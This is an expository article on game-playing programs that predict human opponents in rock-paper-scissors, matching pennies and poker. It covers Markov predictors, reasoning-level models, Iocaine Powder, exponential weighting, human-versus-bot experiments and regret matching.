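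The researchers recruited 52 students, who each played 300 rounds for money. The students had up to 40 seconds for each move, wrote down their own choices as they played, and knew that they were playing against an AI. Forty-one students faced the five-model program with a focus length of 5, and 11 faced a version with ten models and a focus length of 10. The programs beat more than 95% of the students, or at least 50 of the 52. On average, the five-model version won 37 more rounds than it lost, and the ten-model version won 36 more. Against its weakest opponent, the five-model program won 198 rounds, tied 55 and lost 47. One student finished 4 points ahead, a margin that luck could easily explain.

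A margin of 37 over 300 rounds is about 0.12 points a round, and the students' preference for rock explains little of it. They played rock about 107 times each on average, paper 96 times and scissors 97, so always playing paper would have gained only about 10 points. The rest must have come from the order of their moves and from individual preferences that cancel out in the average.

The table shows how each memory length would have scored on its own against the same moves in the 11 games with the ten-model version. It also lists how much data each model had. The combined program averaged 35.6 in these games.

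| Memory (moves) | Possible histories | Average visits to each in 300 rounds | Average score against 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 33 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 11 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 81 | 3.7 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 243 | 1.2 | 38.4 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.4 | 33.1 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.13 | 26.7 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.04 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 0.015 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.005 | 20.5 |

The scores rise as longer memories capture more, then fall as the data run out. They fall later than the visit counts suggest, probably because people with strong habits keep returning to the same few sequences. (The ten-move model's score is odd. Sequences that long should hardly ever recur, so it should have been playing almost at random.)

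Surprisingly, four of the single models outscored the combination. The four-move model would have beaten all 11 students, as the combination did, but by a larger average margin. However, the students were responding to the combined program and might have played differently against a single model, and 11 students are too few to rank the models reliably. Still, there is good reason to expect switching between models to lower the score. The best and worst models in the table differ by about 0.13 points a round, or 1.3 points over ten rounds, while luck gives a ten-round total a standard deviation of about 2.6. Much of the time, then, the program was choosing the luckiest recent model rather than the best one, which is Gelman's problem again, this time in the choice between predictors.

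The combination protects against choosing the wrong memory length beforehand. Its average was higher than the ten models' overall average of 29.3, and Wang and colleagues found that the best length varied greatly from person to person. The two-move model, for instance, would have gained 63 points against one student and lost 14 to another. The researchers suggest using the first part of a match to narrow the choice to two or three models, or letting the models vote with adjustable weights. Elliott's *Online MindReader Game Utilizing Weighted Hedging Trees* describes a free online version of matching pennies that uses a weighted method and collects visitors' games for research.

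### Modelling the player's reasoning

Another way to cope with scarce data is to assume more about the opponent, which leaves less to learn. Tian and colleagues used cognitive hierarchy theory to do this in matching pennies. The theory describes players by their reasoning level, which is the number of steps of "I think that you think" they take before choosing. In their version of the game, the program hides a treasure on the left or right and the person chooses where to dig. The person wins a coin if the sides match and loses one if they don't.

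A level-0 player in this model expects the program to hide the treasure in the same place as last time, and digs there. A level-1 player expects a level-0 program, which hides the treasure away from where the person last dug, so the player switches sides. Each further level is a best response to the one below. The choices repeat after four levels, so a level-4 player digs in the same place as a level-0 player.

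| Level | Where the person digs | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | where the treasure last was | same side | other side |
| 1 | opposite their own last choice | other side | other side |
| 2 | opposite where the treasure last was | other side | same side |
| 3 | their own last choice | same side | same side |

Tian and colleagues assume that people follow their current level's rule about 95% of the time and may change levels between rounds. After a win, levels 0 and 3 both predict staying and levels 1 and 2 both predict changing, so the program only has to distinguish between those pairs. After a loss, it has to distinguish levels 0 and 1 from levels 2 and 3. The program models changes of level with four unknown probabilities, one for each pair, that the person will remain in that pair for the next round. It allows five values for each probability, from 0.1 to 0.9, which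 combined with the four levels gives 2,500 hypotheses about the person.

The program weighs its hypotheses by Bayesian learning. After every round, it raises the probabilities of hypotheses that made the person's actual choice likely and lowers the others, keeping the total at 1. A correct prediction raises a rule's probability by a factor of about 20 relative to a rule that predicted the opposite. To predict the next choice, the program averages over all the hypotheses, weighted by probability. Unlike a program that follows its highest count, it therefore doesn't have to settle on a single explanation after a handful of rounds.

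The program also randomizes its own moves to make its method harder for the person to work out, which lowers its chance of winning a given round. For example, if it estimates a 77% chance that the person will stay, always hiding the treasure on the other side would win 77% of such rounds. The program's rule hides it there only about 77% of the time, so it wins about 65%.

Thirty volunteers played two runs of 150 rounds each, one against this program and one against an opponent that chose sides at random. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell the volunteers that the opponents were different. The program beat 27 of the 30, where random play would have beaten about 14. Its average lead grew throughout the run, while the random opponent's average stayed close to zero.

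Tian and colleagues then ran the program against simulated players who followed their model exactly. It did only slightly better against them than against the volunteers, which the researchers take as indirect evidence that the model captures something important about how people decide. Even if it does, people may not be reasoning about their opponent. The level-0 rule is win-stay/lose-shift, and the four levels cover every combination of staying or changing after a win and after a loss, so a person who only reacts to results would fit the model just as well. According to *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023), Lebiere and Anderson similarly observed in 2011 that many different models of a player can correspond to the same behaviour. This doesn't matter for winning the game as long as the predictions are right. But the experiment compared the program only with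 random play, not with a simpler predictor such as Shannon's, so it doesn't show whether the levels helped.

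## Choosing a move when the opponent may be predicting too

If a program predicts rock, the obvious reply is paper. But an opponent who foresees paper will play scissors, so the program should then play rock. An opponent who foresees rock will play paper, making scissors the best reply, and one who foresees scissors will play rock, making paper the best reply again. From there the replies repeat, so reasoning further doesn't determine where the program should stop.

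Assuming that the opponent is rational doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors either. In Kuhn poker, a rational player never calls a bet with a Jack, but in rock-paper-scissors each move is the best response for a player who expects the move it beats. All three moves therefore remain possible even if both players are rational, each knows that the other is, and so on without end. The program has to learn from the opponent's play how many steps ahead they are thinking.

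A program can benefit from countering an opponent's anticipation even when the opponent is more likely to follow habit. Suppose the opponent's habit in rock-paper-scissors points to rock. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the average score for paper is the probability of rock minus the probability of scissors, and the average score for rock is the probability of scissors minus the probability of paper. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, rock scores higher than paper whenever the probability of scissors is above one third. For example, if there is a 45% chance that the opponent follows the habit, a 40% chance that they foresee paper and play scissors, and a 15% chance that they play paper, then paper scores 0.05 on average and rock scores 0.25. Rock does better here because it beats scissors and still ties if the opponent follows the habit, while paper loses to scissors.

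### Iocaine Powder

In September 1999 Darse Billings, a games researcher at the University of Alberta, ran the First International RoShamBo Programming Competition (RoShamBo is rock-paper-scissors). The entries played each other and a standard set of "dummy bots" with exploitable weaknesses (Billings, 2000). Dan Egnor's program Iocaine Powder won. It is named after the poison in *The Princess Bride*, where a Sicilian tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by reasoning about what the opponent expects him to think.

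Iocaine Powder's basic predictor searches the match for earlier occurrences of the latest moves, much like the predictor Breazu and colleagues built for matching pennies. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (2019) calls the next layer "Sicilian reasoning". In this layer, the program compares how well several degrees of guessing and second-guessing have performed, including the possibility that the opponent is doing the same.

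*Rock paper scissors algorithms*, a web page on programming the game, describes six ways to use any predictor. Three start from a prediction of the opponent's move. The other three swap the players' positions, so that the predictor estimates what an opponent using the same method would expect the program to play. The table shows all six when the predictor returns rock.

| Variant | Rock is the predicted move of | The opponent will therefore play | The program plays | Reasoning level |
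|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | the opponent | rock, from habit | paper | 0 |
| P1 | the opponent | scissors, expecting paper | rock | 2 |
| P2 | the opponent | paper, expecting rock | scissors | 4 |
| P′0 | the program | paper, expecting rock | scissors | 1 |
| P′1 | the program | rock, expecting scissors | paper | 3 |
| P′2 | the program | scissors, expecting paper | rock | 5 |

In the last column, level 0 is a player who simply replies to the opponent's past moves, and each higher level is a reply to the one below. Even levels depend on the opponent's history and odd levels on the program's own. Level 6 would be P0 again. Both sets of variants are needed because the two predictions usually differ. An opponent with no habits of their own may still react predictably to the program's habits.

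After each round, the program can work out what every variant would have played, including those it didn't use, and score them all. Whatever the opponent does, exactly one of P0, P1 and P2 wins, one ties and one loses, so their scores always add up to zero. A variant therefore has to keep winning before its score is good evidence that it works. Against an opponent who plays at random, the best of these three will typically be nearly 3 points above zero after ten rounds by luck alone, and the best of all six about 3.5 points above.

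The scores also have to discount old rounds. Suppose the opponent predicts the program's moves correctly for 20 rounds and plays to beat them. P′0 wins all 20 rounds and P′1 ties them. Then the opponent notices and reasons one step further, so that P′0 loses every round and P′1 wins. If the program compares totals for the whole match, it will lose ten rounds before P′1 draws level. If it compares only the last five rounds, P′1 takes the lead after two losses. But a program that looks at only a few rounds will often abandon a variant that is still working, as with the choice between Markov models. Iocaine Powder has another layer that chooses among several strategies.

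Iocaine Powder won all 25 tournaments of the open competition and finished first in all six sets of 25 tournaments among the best entries, according to a competition write-up quoted by Boing Boing (2002). The write-up calls it a generation ahead of its time, but other programmers caught up quickly. The International Computer Games Association's page *Roshambo* lists it third in the second competition, in July 2000, behind Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg and Doug Meserve's Meminator.

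Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, told entrants that random play was not allowed and would finish in the middle of the field anyway. A later online contest with up to 1,000 rounds per match also gave entrants a reason to avoid random play. Random programs there win about half of their matches, while the leaders win 80% to 90%, according to RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions*. These results come from programs playing each other, and many of those programs predict their opponents. A program may have little reason to use the higher variants against people.

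### Weighting predictors by their record

A program that always uses the predictor with the highest score is as predictable as fictitious play, since an opponent can keep the same scores. To prevent this, a program can choose among its predictors at random and give better odds to those with better records. In the standard method, known as exponential weights or Hedge, the probability of using predictor *i* is

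$$p_i = \frac{e^{\eta S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta S_j}},$$

where $S_i$ is the predictor's total score so far and $\eta$ sets how strongly the program favours the leaders. With $\eta = 0.1$, which suits a match of a few hundred rounds, three predictors with scores of 10, 0 and −10 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the scores spread to 20, 0 and −20, the leader's probability rises to 87%.

This method has a no-regret guarantee. Regret here is the difference between what the best single predictor would have earned over the whole match and what the program did earn. With *N* predictors, *T* rounds, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a suitable $\eta$, the program's average regret is at most

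$$\sqrt{2T \ln N},$$

whatever the opponent does. The total can grow, but the regret per round shrinks toward zero. In rock-paper-scissors the guarantee also limits losses. The scores of P0, P1 and P2 add up to zero, so the best of them can't be negative, and a program that includes all three will at worst lose a little per round in a long match. This holds even if the opponent has read the program's code, as long as they can't predict its random draws.

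The guarantee is weak in short matches. With six predictors and 300 rounds the limit is 33 points, almost as much as the 37 by which Wang, Huang and colleagues' five-model program beat its average student. Over 10,000 rounds it is 189 points, or 0.02 a round. (These are worst cases, and regret is usually lower.)

The guarantee also depends on the predictors. If none of them can predict the opponent, the program is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best of these poor predictors. Nor does the guarantee ensure that the program keeps up with an opponent who changes level, because the comparison is with one predictor used from start to finish. Against the example opponent who caught on after 20 rounds, a program that switched variants at the right moment would score higher than any one variant used throughout, and a program could have no regret yet score far lower than the one that switched.

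The calculation scores each predictor against the moves the opponent actually made. If the program had used another predictor throughout, the opponent would have seen different moves and might have replied differently. Low regret therefore doesn't mean the program has found the best way to play against someone who reacts to its moves. An opponent who understands the learning rule may also be able to steer its choices.

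### What each extra level earns in simulations

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, isolated the value of deeper reasoning by simulating players who differed only in the highest reasoning level they could use and in how quickly they learned. This value can't be isolated from competition results, because competing programs differ in other ways too.

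The paper's level-0 player estimates the probability of each opponent move, giving recent rounds more weight, and plays the best response. A level-1 player also estimates what the opponent expects it to play and predicts how a level-0 opponent would respond. It then blends the two predictions according to its confidence in the level-1 prediction. In one example, the player's level-0 estimate is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, which alone would favour playing paper. But the player thinks the opponent expects it to play rock with 40% probability, paper with 50% and scissors with 10%, so a level-0 opponent would play paper. With a confidence of 0.9 in this second prediction, the blended estimate is 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors, so the player chooses scissors.

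Confidence starts at zero and changes with results. If $\lambda$ is the learning speed, between 0 and 1, a correct prediction changes a confidence of *c* to $\lambda + (1-\lambda)c$, and a wrong one reduces it to $(1-\lambda)c$. With a learning speed of 0.6, the player in the example would go from 0.9 to 0.96 after a correct prediction. A higher level gains confidence only when it is right and every lower level from 1 up is wrong, so a player doesn't assume the opponent is reasoning more deeply than is needed to explain the results.

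De Weerd and colleagues had each level play the one below it, in 500 trials of 20 games for each combination of learning speeds. The level-1 player beat the level-0 player on average whenever its learning speed was above 0.1, and won almost every game when both players learned fast. Level 2 did nearly as well against level 1, but level 3 did much worse against level 2. The level-3 player averaged more than half a point per game only if its opponent didn't learn at all, and a fast-learning level-3 player lost to a slow-learning level-2 opponent. Level 4 had no advantage over level 3. Whichever player learned faster tended to win.

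Part of the explanation could be that a three-move game allows only three different predictions. The researchers therefore repeated the simulations in a five-move game, where each move beats one other and loses to one other. Level 3 could now handle an opponent who didn't learn, but its advantage over an ordinary level-2 opponent was still small. The same pattern appeared in a bidding game that requires planning over five rounds.

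De Weerd and colleagues think a level-3 player struggles to exploit a level-2 opponent because the opponent changes strategy so often. Both players begin at level 0 and move up as their predictions succeed. Once both are acting at level 2, the opponent's predictions all fail, because it can only model players up to level 1. It loses confidence and drops back toward level 0. When the level-3 player drops to level 1 to exploit this, the opponent recognizes level-1 play and moves up again.

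In another five-move game, each move loses to two others, so a player who predicts the opponent's move may have two equally good replies. Deeper reasoning generally earned less there. This suggests that the shallower player can defend itself simply by choosing at random between replies that are about equally good.

### Is one step beyond the opponent enough?

A common rule of thumb is to think exactly one step further than the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, this works against an opponent who always reasons at the same level. If the opponent is going to play rock, thinking one step further leads to paper, which wins. Assuming one more round of anticipation leads to rock, which ties, and assuming two more leads to scissors, which loses.

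The simulated players were more flexible, because a player capable of level 3 can also act at level 1. De Weerd and colleagues found that players did about equally well when the gap in ability exceeded one level. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, tested this more directly in a hide-and-seek game equivalent to matching pennies. They matched players of levels 0 to 4 in every combination, 500 times each, and compared their earnings after 512 rounds. The players used Bayesian learning to estimate both the opponent's level and how the opponent learned. The higher-level player always earned more, but its lead shrank as the gap widened, because it had more possibilities to tell apart.

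So the rule is right about the level a player should act on, but a capacity for deeper reasoning is still useful because it lets the player follow an opponent who moves to higher levels. The extra capacity makes learning slower or less accurate, and it can also require much more computation. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), which simulates buyers who try to mislead a seller about what they want, estimates that a level-*k* player with *M* possible models of the other side must solve $M^k$ planning problems. In that simulation, the level-2 seller became so suspicious that a level-3 buyer acted much like a level-1 buyer.

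In simple games, a player may gain more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from reasoning about the opponent's beliefs. Additional simulations by de Weerd and colleagues suggest this is true of rock-paper-scissors, and the result fits the success of Markov predictors against people.

### People against programs of different levels

In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) analysed the play of 26 people against their simulated players. Each person played 60 rounds of hide-and-seek against each of four programs. One program chose sides at random but picked one side 65% of the time, and the others used level-0, level-1 and level-2 reasoning. People had 1.3 seconds to choose where to look, and the researchers led them to believe the hiders were other people in the room. Everyone then played four more games against the same kinds of program, but the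 screen showed two slot machines and the instructions described a gambling task.

A player's score was the number of correct choices minus the number of wrong ones. People averaged 1.79 in hide-and-seek and −1.28 at the slot machines. These margins are small, equivalent to choosing correctly about 51.5% and 49% of the time. The slot-machine result was only just statistically significant, but the evidence for a difference between the two settings was stronger (p = 0.002).

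People did worse against higher-level programs in both settings. In hide-and-seek they beat the biased program and levels 0 and 1, and broke even against level 2. At the slot machines they beat the biased program, broke even against level 0 and lost to levels 1 and 2. They weren't good at exploiting even the biased program. Always choosing its favourite side would have gained 18 points on average, but in hide-and-seek people's average gains against all four programs add up to only about 7.

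Devaine and colleagues conclude that people reason about an opponent's beliefs when they think they have an opponent, and that this reasoning protects them. In the models fitted to hide-and-seek choices, level 2 described about twice as many people as level 1, and level 3 described almost nobody. For the slot machines, models without such reasoning fitted better, including win-stay/lose-shift. If the hide-and-seek fits are right, a program would have to reason at level 3 to be one step beyond most people, and the experiment didn't include a level 3 program.

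The scores may have a simpler explanation, though. At the slot machines, people tended to choose the side that had just won. A level-1 program predicts this and hides on the other side. In hide-and-seek, people copied the last winning side less and switched their own choice more. That is enough to beat a level-0 program, which predicts that people will repeat their recent choices. Believing they faced a human could have changed these habits without making anyone think several steps ahead. Hide-and-seek also always came first, so people may have been more tired at the slot machines, although they did equally well against the biased program in both settings, which is evidence against this explanation.

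When people thought they were playing each other, raising the program's level from 0 to 2 stopped it from losing but didn't make it win. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested a five-model program that didn't model its opponents' beliefs, and it gained about 0.12 points a round against students who knew they were playing an AI. The two experiments used different games and time limits, so their results can't be used to rank the methods, but they give no reason to expect a program to win much by adding levels unless it also has a good record of the person's habits.

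## How well people detect and resist a machine that predicts them

The five-model program that beat nearly all of its student opponents used several patterns at once, so its success doesn't show which habits the students could have broken. In 2021, Brockbank and Vul tested people against one pattern at a time. They recruited 194 undergraduates, excluded two, and had each of the others play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of eight adaptive bots. These bots update their predictions of the opponent's moves during the match and play to beat them. The students played online at home, with 10 seconds for each move and a running score on the screen. The researchers told them nothing about who or what they were playing.

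The researchers measured each bot's success as its wins minus the person's wins. A bot could win reliably only if it could predict people's moves.

### Three sizes of memory

Like a Markov model, each bot counted how often the person made each choice next in each kind of situation. It predicted the most common choice, breaking ties at random, and played the move that beats it. Each situation has three possible choices, so a bot that tracked one, three or nine situations needed 3, 9 or 27 counts, or "cells".

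The self-transition bot, one of the 3-cell bots, kept a single tally of how often the person stayed with their last move, upgraded or downgraded. If someone had stayed 30 times, upgraded 45 times and downgraded 25 times, then after they played rock the bot would predict paper and play scissors.

One of the 9-cell bots tallied the same three choices separately after wins, ties and losses, so it could detect win-stay/lose-shift, which would be hard to see in a single tally.

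One of the 27-cell bots further split its tallies by whether the person had stayed, upgraded or downgraded in the previous round. It could learn, for example, that someone who had just upgraded usually upgraded again after a win but stayed after a loss. Shannon's machine recorded much the same information.

The bots were also simple in that they didn't discount old rounds, didn't compare the average payoffs of all three replies, and randomized only to break ties.

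### People beat the small memories and lost to the large ones

In the table, "won" means that the average margin was significantly different from zero.

| What the bot based its prediction on | Cells | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person's moves relate to their own last move (self-transition) | 3 | 21 | People won; 17 finished ahead |
| How the person's moves relate to the bot's last move (opponent-transition) | 3 | 26 | People won; 22 finished ahead |
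| The person's last move | 9 | 24 | No significant difference |
| The bot's last move | 9 | 28 | People won |
| The result of the last round | 9 | 22 | No significant difference |
| Both players' last moves | 27 | 25 | Bot won |
| The person's last two moves | 27 | 20 | Bot won; it finished ahead of 16 people |
| The last result and the person's last change | 27 | 26 | Bot won; it finished ahead of 22 people |

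The average margins ranged from about 50 wins in favour of the people to about 50 in favour of the bot. A margin of 50 wins is 0.17 points a round, somewhat more than the five-model program gained against the students it played.

The bot that looked for win-stay/lose-shift and similar habits broke even. People either had little tendency toward these habits to begin with or suppressed them once the habits started making them lose.

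Brockbank and Vul also compared the bots' results with their earlier experiment, in which people played each other. For each of the eight patterns, they had estimated how many more rounds an opponent would win than lose by fully exploiting it. The average estimates correlated at 0.958 with the bots' actual margins. So people lost by the most to the bots that exploited the patterns people had shown most strongly against each other.

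The correlation may overstate the connection, though. The estimates ran from about 40 to 90 wins, well above what the bots achieved, and Brockbank and Vul call the assumptions behind them idealistic. If an estimate uses the same 300 rounds to find a habit and to exploit it, even a random player will seem exploitable, because some choices will be more common by luck. The apparent margin against a random player would be about 15 wins for a table with 3 cells, 25 with 9 and 44 with 27. Larger tables would then produce higher estimates even if people had no habits, which would account for part of the correlation.

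### How to beat a bot without randomizing

Random play would only have tied with the 3-cell bots. To beat them, people had to play the move that beats the bot's reply more often than they played the move the bot predicted. They could do this even if their play followed a pattern.

*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) reuses the matches of the 21 students who faced the self-transition bot. It points out that each time a person makes one kind of change, the count for that change goes up by one, so that change's chance of winning the next round can only stay the same or fall. A person can exploit this by repeating a change until it loses, then switching to another.

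The table shows an invented example. The person has stayed 13 times, upgraded 12 times and downgraded 11 times, and has just played rock. They downgrade until they lose, then start upgrading.

| Stay / upgrade / downgrade counts | Bot predicts | Bot plays | Person plays | Person's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 / 12 / 11 | stay (rock) | paper | scissors | win |
| 13 / 12 / 12 | stay (scissors) | rock | paper | win |
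| 13 / 12 / 13 | downgrade (rock), chosen at random from a tie | paper | rock | loss |
| 13 / 12 / 14 | downgrade (scissors) | rock | paper | win |
| 13 / 13 / 14 | downgrade (rock) | paper | scissors | win |

When upgrading stops working, the person should stay until staying loses, and then downgrade again. In the long run, a person following this rule wins about seven rounds for every two they lose, a gain of 0.56 points a round, without having to count anything. Choosing the wrong replacement does little harm, because once the bot predicts downgrading, upgrading wins and staying ties.

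People's average margins were much smaller than this, so they weren't following the rule consistently. Brockbank's doctoral dissertation, *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (2023), examined what they did instead. Students who faced the opponent-transition bot had stronger preferences among staying, upgrading and downgrading than students who faced the self-transition bot, which would have punished those preferences. Similarly, students who faced the self-transition bot had stronger preferences among copying the opponent's last move, beating it and losing to it.

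Brockbank then simulated 1,000 players who made the same change in every round against the opponent-transition bot. About 36% of them finished 40 to 80 wins ahead, most of the others roughly broke even, and about 10% lost every round because they were caught in a loop. For example, a player who always upgrades might lose the first two rounds, with rock against paper and then paper against scissors. The player's second move copied the bot's first, so the bot predicts another copy, scissors, and plays rock. The player upgrades from paper to scissors and loses, and keeps losing in the same way unless they stop upgrading.

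The same approach didn't explain how people beat the self-transition bot. Simulated players who always responded the same way to its last move broke even at best. Brockbank concludes that people must have done something subtler. They may have switched changes after a loss, as in the table, but the simulations didn't include that strategy.

Brockbank and Vul argue that people could have won as they did only by picking up on regularities in how the bots adapted. This may give people too much credit, because someone could beat the self-transition bot without noticing anything about it. That bot predicts whichever of staying, upgrading and downgrading the player has done most often. Someone who balanced the three, as people often balance heads and tails when they try to be random, would avoid that choice. But balancing alone wouldn't explain why students' preferences differed according to which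 bot they faced, so at least some of them were probably responding to their opponent.

### Why the larger memories won

Brockbank and Vul found that memory size predicted the results well, but they don't conclude that limited human memory is the cause. The bots also differed in how many facts they combined, such as the person's last move, the bot's last move and the result. People might be able to remember these facts but not work out how to use them in the time available. Brockbank and Vul suggest testing this by showing people the bot's strategy throughout the match. If people still lost, their difficulty would be using the information rather than remembering it.

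At each memory size, people did better against bots that tracked a player's responses to the bot's moves than against bots that tracked patterns in the player's own moves. Neither explanation accounts for this, and Brockbank and Vul know of no theory that clearly does.

A bot with a larger memory may also win simply because it predicts better. The bot that used the person's last two moves had all the information available to the bot that used only the last one, and could detect additional patterns. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of how hard a bot was to understand from the effect of how well it predicted. But it does show that people didn't protect themselves by playing randomly.

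Lack of effort is a less likely explanation for the differences between bots. The undergraduates rated how closely they had watched their opponent, how focused they had been on winning and whether they had tried to win every round, and their answers didn't differ significantly from bot to bot. They received course credit for taking part, though, and might all have tried harder with more at stake. People with money to lose or more practice might break more of their habits.

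However, each bot tracked only one pattern and kept tracking it even while losing. A program with several predictors, like the five-model one, could switch predictors when a person started beating the current one. Beating the 3-cell bots is therefore weak evidence that people could resist a program designed to win.

### Finding patterns in an opponent's moves

A person playing against an adaptive bot has to deal with their own habits and the bot's at the same time. Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, paired the adaptive-bot experiment with one in which the bots followed fixed patterns. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, count 411 people in the combined dataset. The adaptive-bot portion reuses the 2021 data, so it doesn't independently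 confirm the 2021 results.

In the new experiment, 218 students each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots. In each round, the bot had a 90% chance of following its rule and a 5% chance of making each of the other two moves. A player who knew the rule could therefore win 90% of the rounds, while one who played at random would win a third of them.

Four of the bots had simple rules, such as always upgrading or copying the person's last move. According to Brockbank's dissertation, people won between 59% and 67% of rounds against these bots on average, and they caught on early. Two other bots changed their behaviour according to the last result, and people won 41% and 40% of rounds against them. The last bot had nine rules, one for each combination of the last result and its own last change. People won 34% of rounds against it, which was no better than chance.

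Even the 41% and 40% don't mean that people worked out the rules. During the last 100 rounds, they won significantly more often than chance only after ties. Playing the same move every round could produce this pattern against one of the two bots, which stayed after a win, upgraded after a loss and downgraded after a tie. If a person who always plays paper beats the bot's rock, the bot upgrades to paper and they tie. It then downgrades to rock and loses again. Wins and ties alternate until one of the bot's random moves breaks the sequence, so the person wins after every tie without knowing that the bot reacts to results.

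Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in their second experiment, with 196 paid online participants who knew they were playing a computer algorithm. (Another 129 people had failed an attention check.) One algorithm tended to stay after winning and upgrade after losing, while the other tended to downgrade after winning and stay after losing. Each followed its rule 80% of the time after a win or loss and played at random after a tie.

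After 100 rounds, people were an average of 4.7 wins ahead of the algorithm that stayed after winning, and 19.1 ahead of the one that stayed after losing. Someone who knew either rule could have finished about 60 ahead. People noticed when the algorithm tended to repeat its move, but not which move it tended to switch to. Against the algorithm that stayed after losing, they often correctly repeated a winning move. After a loss, they should have switched to the move that had just beaten them, because the algorithm tended to switch to the move they had just played, but they showed no significant preference for doing so.

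People can spot the direction in which an opponent changes its moves when that direction is always the same, as they did against Brockbank and Vul's upgrading bot. They struggle when it depends on who won the previous round. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, found that people learned to exploit computer opponents even when this meant going against their own win-stay/lose-shift habit, which suggests the habit isn't the obstacle. People may fail because they don't think to sort the opponent's moves by result.

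### Finding the rule or using it

*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of a human player built around GPT-4o, a language model. The program asks GPT-4o to suggest strategies the opponent might be using. Each suggestion gains points when it predicts the opponent's move correctly and loses points when it doesn't. The program uses the best suggestions so far to predict the opponent's next move, and GPT-4o then chooses its own move based on the leading suggestion.

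The program's results resembled people's against most of the seven fixed-pattern bots. It won 74% to 77% of rounds against three of the simple bots, did only modestly better than chance against the two that reacted to results, and performed at chance against the one with nine rules. The exception was the bot that copied its opponent's last move. People beat it easily, but the program often misidentified its strategy and won less than a third of the rounds.

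Cross and colleagues then gave the program a correct description of its opponent's strategy. Its win rate rose above 80% against every bot except the hardest, which it still struggled to beat and whose nine rules took 352 words to describe. The program did nearly as well when it had to pick the correct description from a list of all seven. So against the bots that reacted to results, it could recognize and use the right rule but had failed to generate it.

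Testing more suggestions at once barely helped, and making GPT-4o's suggestions more varied lowered the program's scores against all the bots it had been beating. Hints helped much more. When the researchers told the program to check whether the opponent's changes depended on the last result, it won 67% and 72% of rounds against the two bots that reacted to results. When they gave it an example of a similar rule instead, its win rates against those bots rose to 47% and 58%.

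These results justify testing the same explanation in people, but they don't show that people fail for the same reason. A program can match people's scores without choosing moves as they do, and this one played differently from people against the copying bot. The resemblance also depends on the language model. A version based on Llama 3 beat the copying bot but performed at chance against the bots that always upgraded or always downgraded. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues found that newer language models outperform people against the same set of bots.

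Cross and colleagues haven't tried the hints on people. They expect that many people who knew the rule would do well even against the hardest bot, given more time, more motivation and tools such as a way to take notes. If so, how well a person resists a predicting machine may depend heavily on what they know about it, as Shannon's success against his own machine suggests.

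## How poker programs beat professionals without modelling them

Shannon could beat his own machine because he knew the rules it followed. In a two-player zero-sum game, knowing an opponent's strategy doesn't help if it is an equilibrium strategy. Such a strategy can also win at poker, because people make enough outright mistakes. The designers of the best poker programs therefore tried to compute approximate equilibrium strategies instead of working out how a particular person plays. They had to approximate because the games were far too large to solve exactly.

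### Regret matching

Their main method grew out of regret matching, a learning rule that Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, credit it with a revolution in how computers play bluffing games. For each action, the player keeps a running total $R(a)$ of how much more that action would have earned than the one they actually played. In the next round they choose each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero:

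$$p(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}.$$

If no total is positive, they choose uniformly at random.

Suppose Alice plays rock and loses to Bob's paper, scoring −1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Rock's regret is 0 because she played it. So in the next round she plays rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose she plays scissors and Bob plays rock. She loses again, which adds 1 to rock's total and 2 to paper's. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so her next mix is 1/6 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/3 scissors.

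Alice bases her current mix on Bob's past moves, so he could exploit it. But if both players use regret matching in a zero-sum game, each player's average mix over all rounds approaches an equilibrium strategy, as Nebel and Mattmüller note in *Game Theory*.

To prove this, suppose Alice earned an average of $U$ a round against Bob, and each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. No fixed strategy would have earned Alice more than $U + \varepsilon$ a round against the moves Bob made, so no opponent can average more than that against Bob's average strategy. By the same reasoning, Alice's average strategy earns at least $U - \varepsilon$ against anyone. The value of the game must lie between these bounds, so each average strategy guarantees a result within $2\varepsilon$ of that value. Regret matching drives $\varepsilon$ toward zero as more rounds are played. The proof depends on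 Bob winning whatever Alice loses.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Poker players make a series of decisions in each hand without seeing each other's cards. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues published in 2007, applies regret matching separately to every situation a player can recognize. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds a Queen and faces a bet can't tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. CFR therefore keeps one set of regrets for "Queen, facing a bet" and uses the same probabilities of calling and folding whichever card the opponent has.

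The program plays against a copy of itself. After iteration $T$, the regret for action $a$ in situation $I$ is

$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ v^t(I,a) - v^t(I) \right],$$

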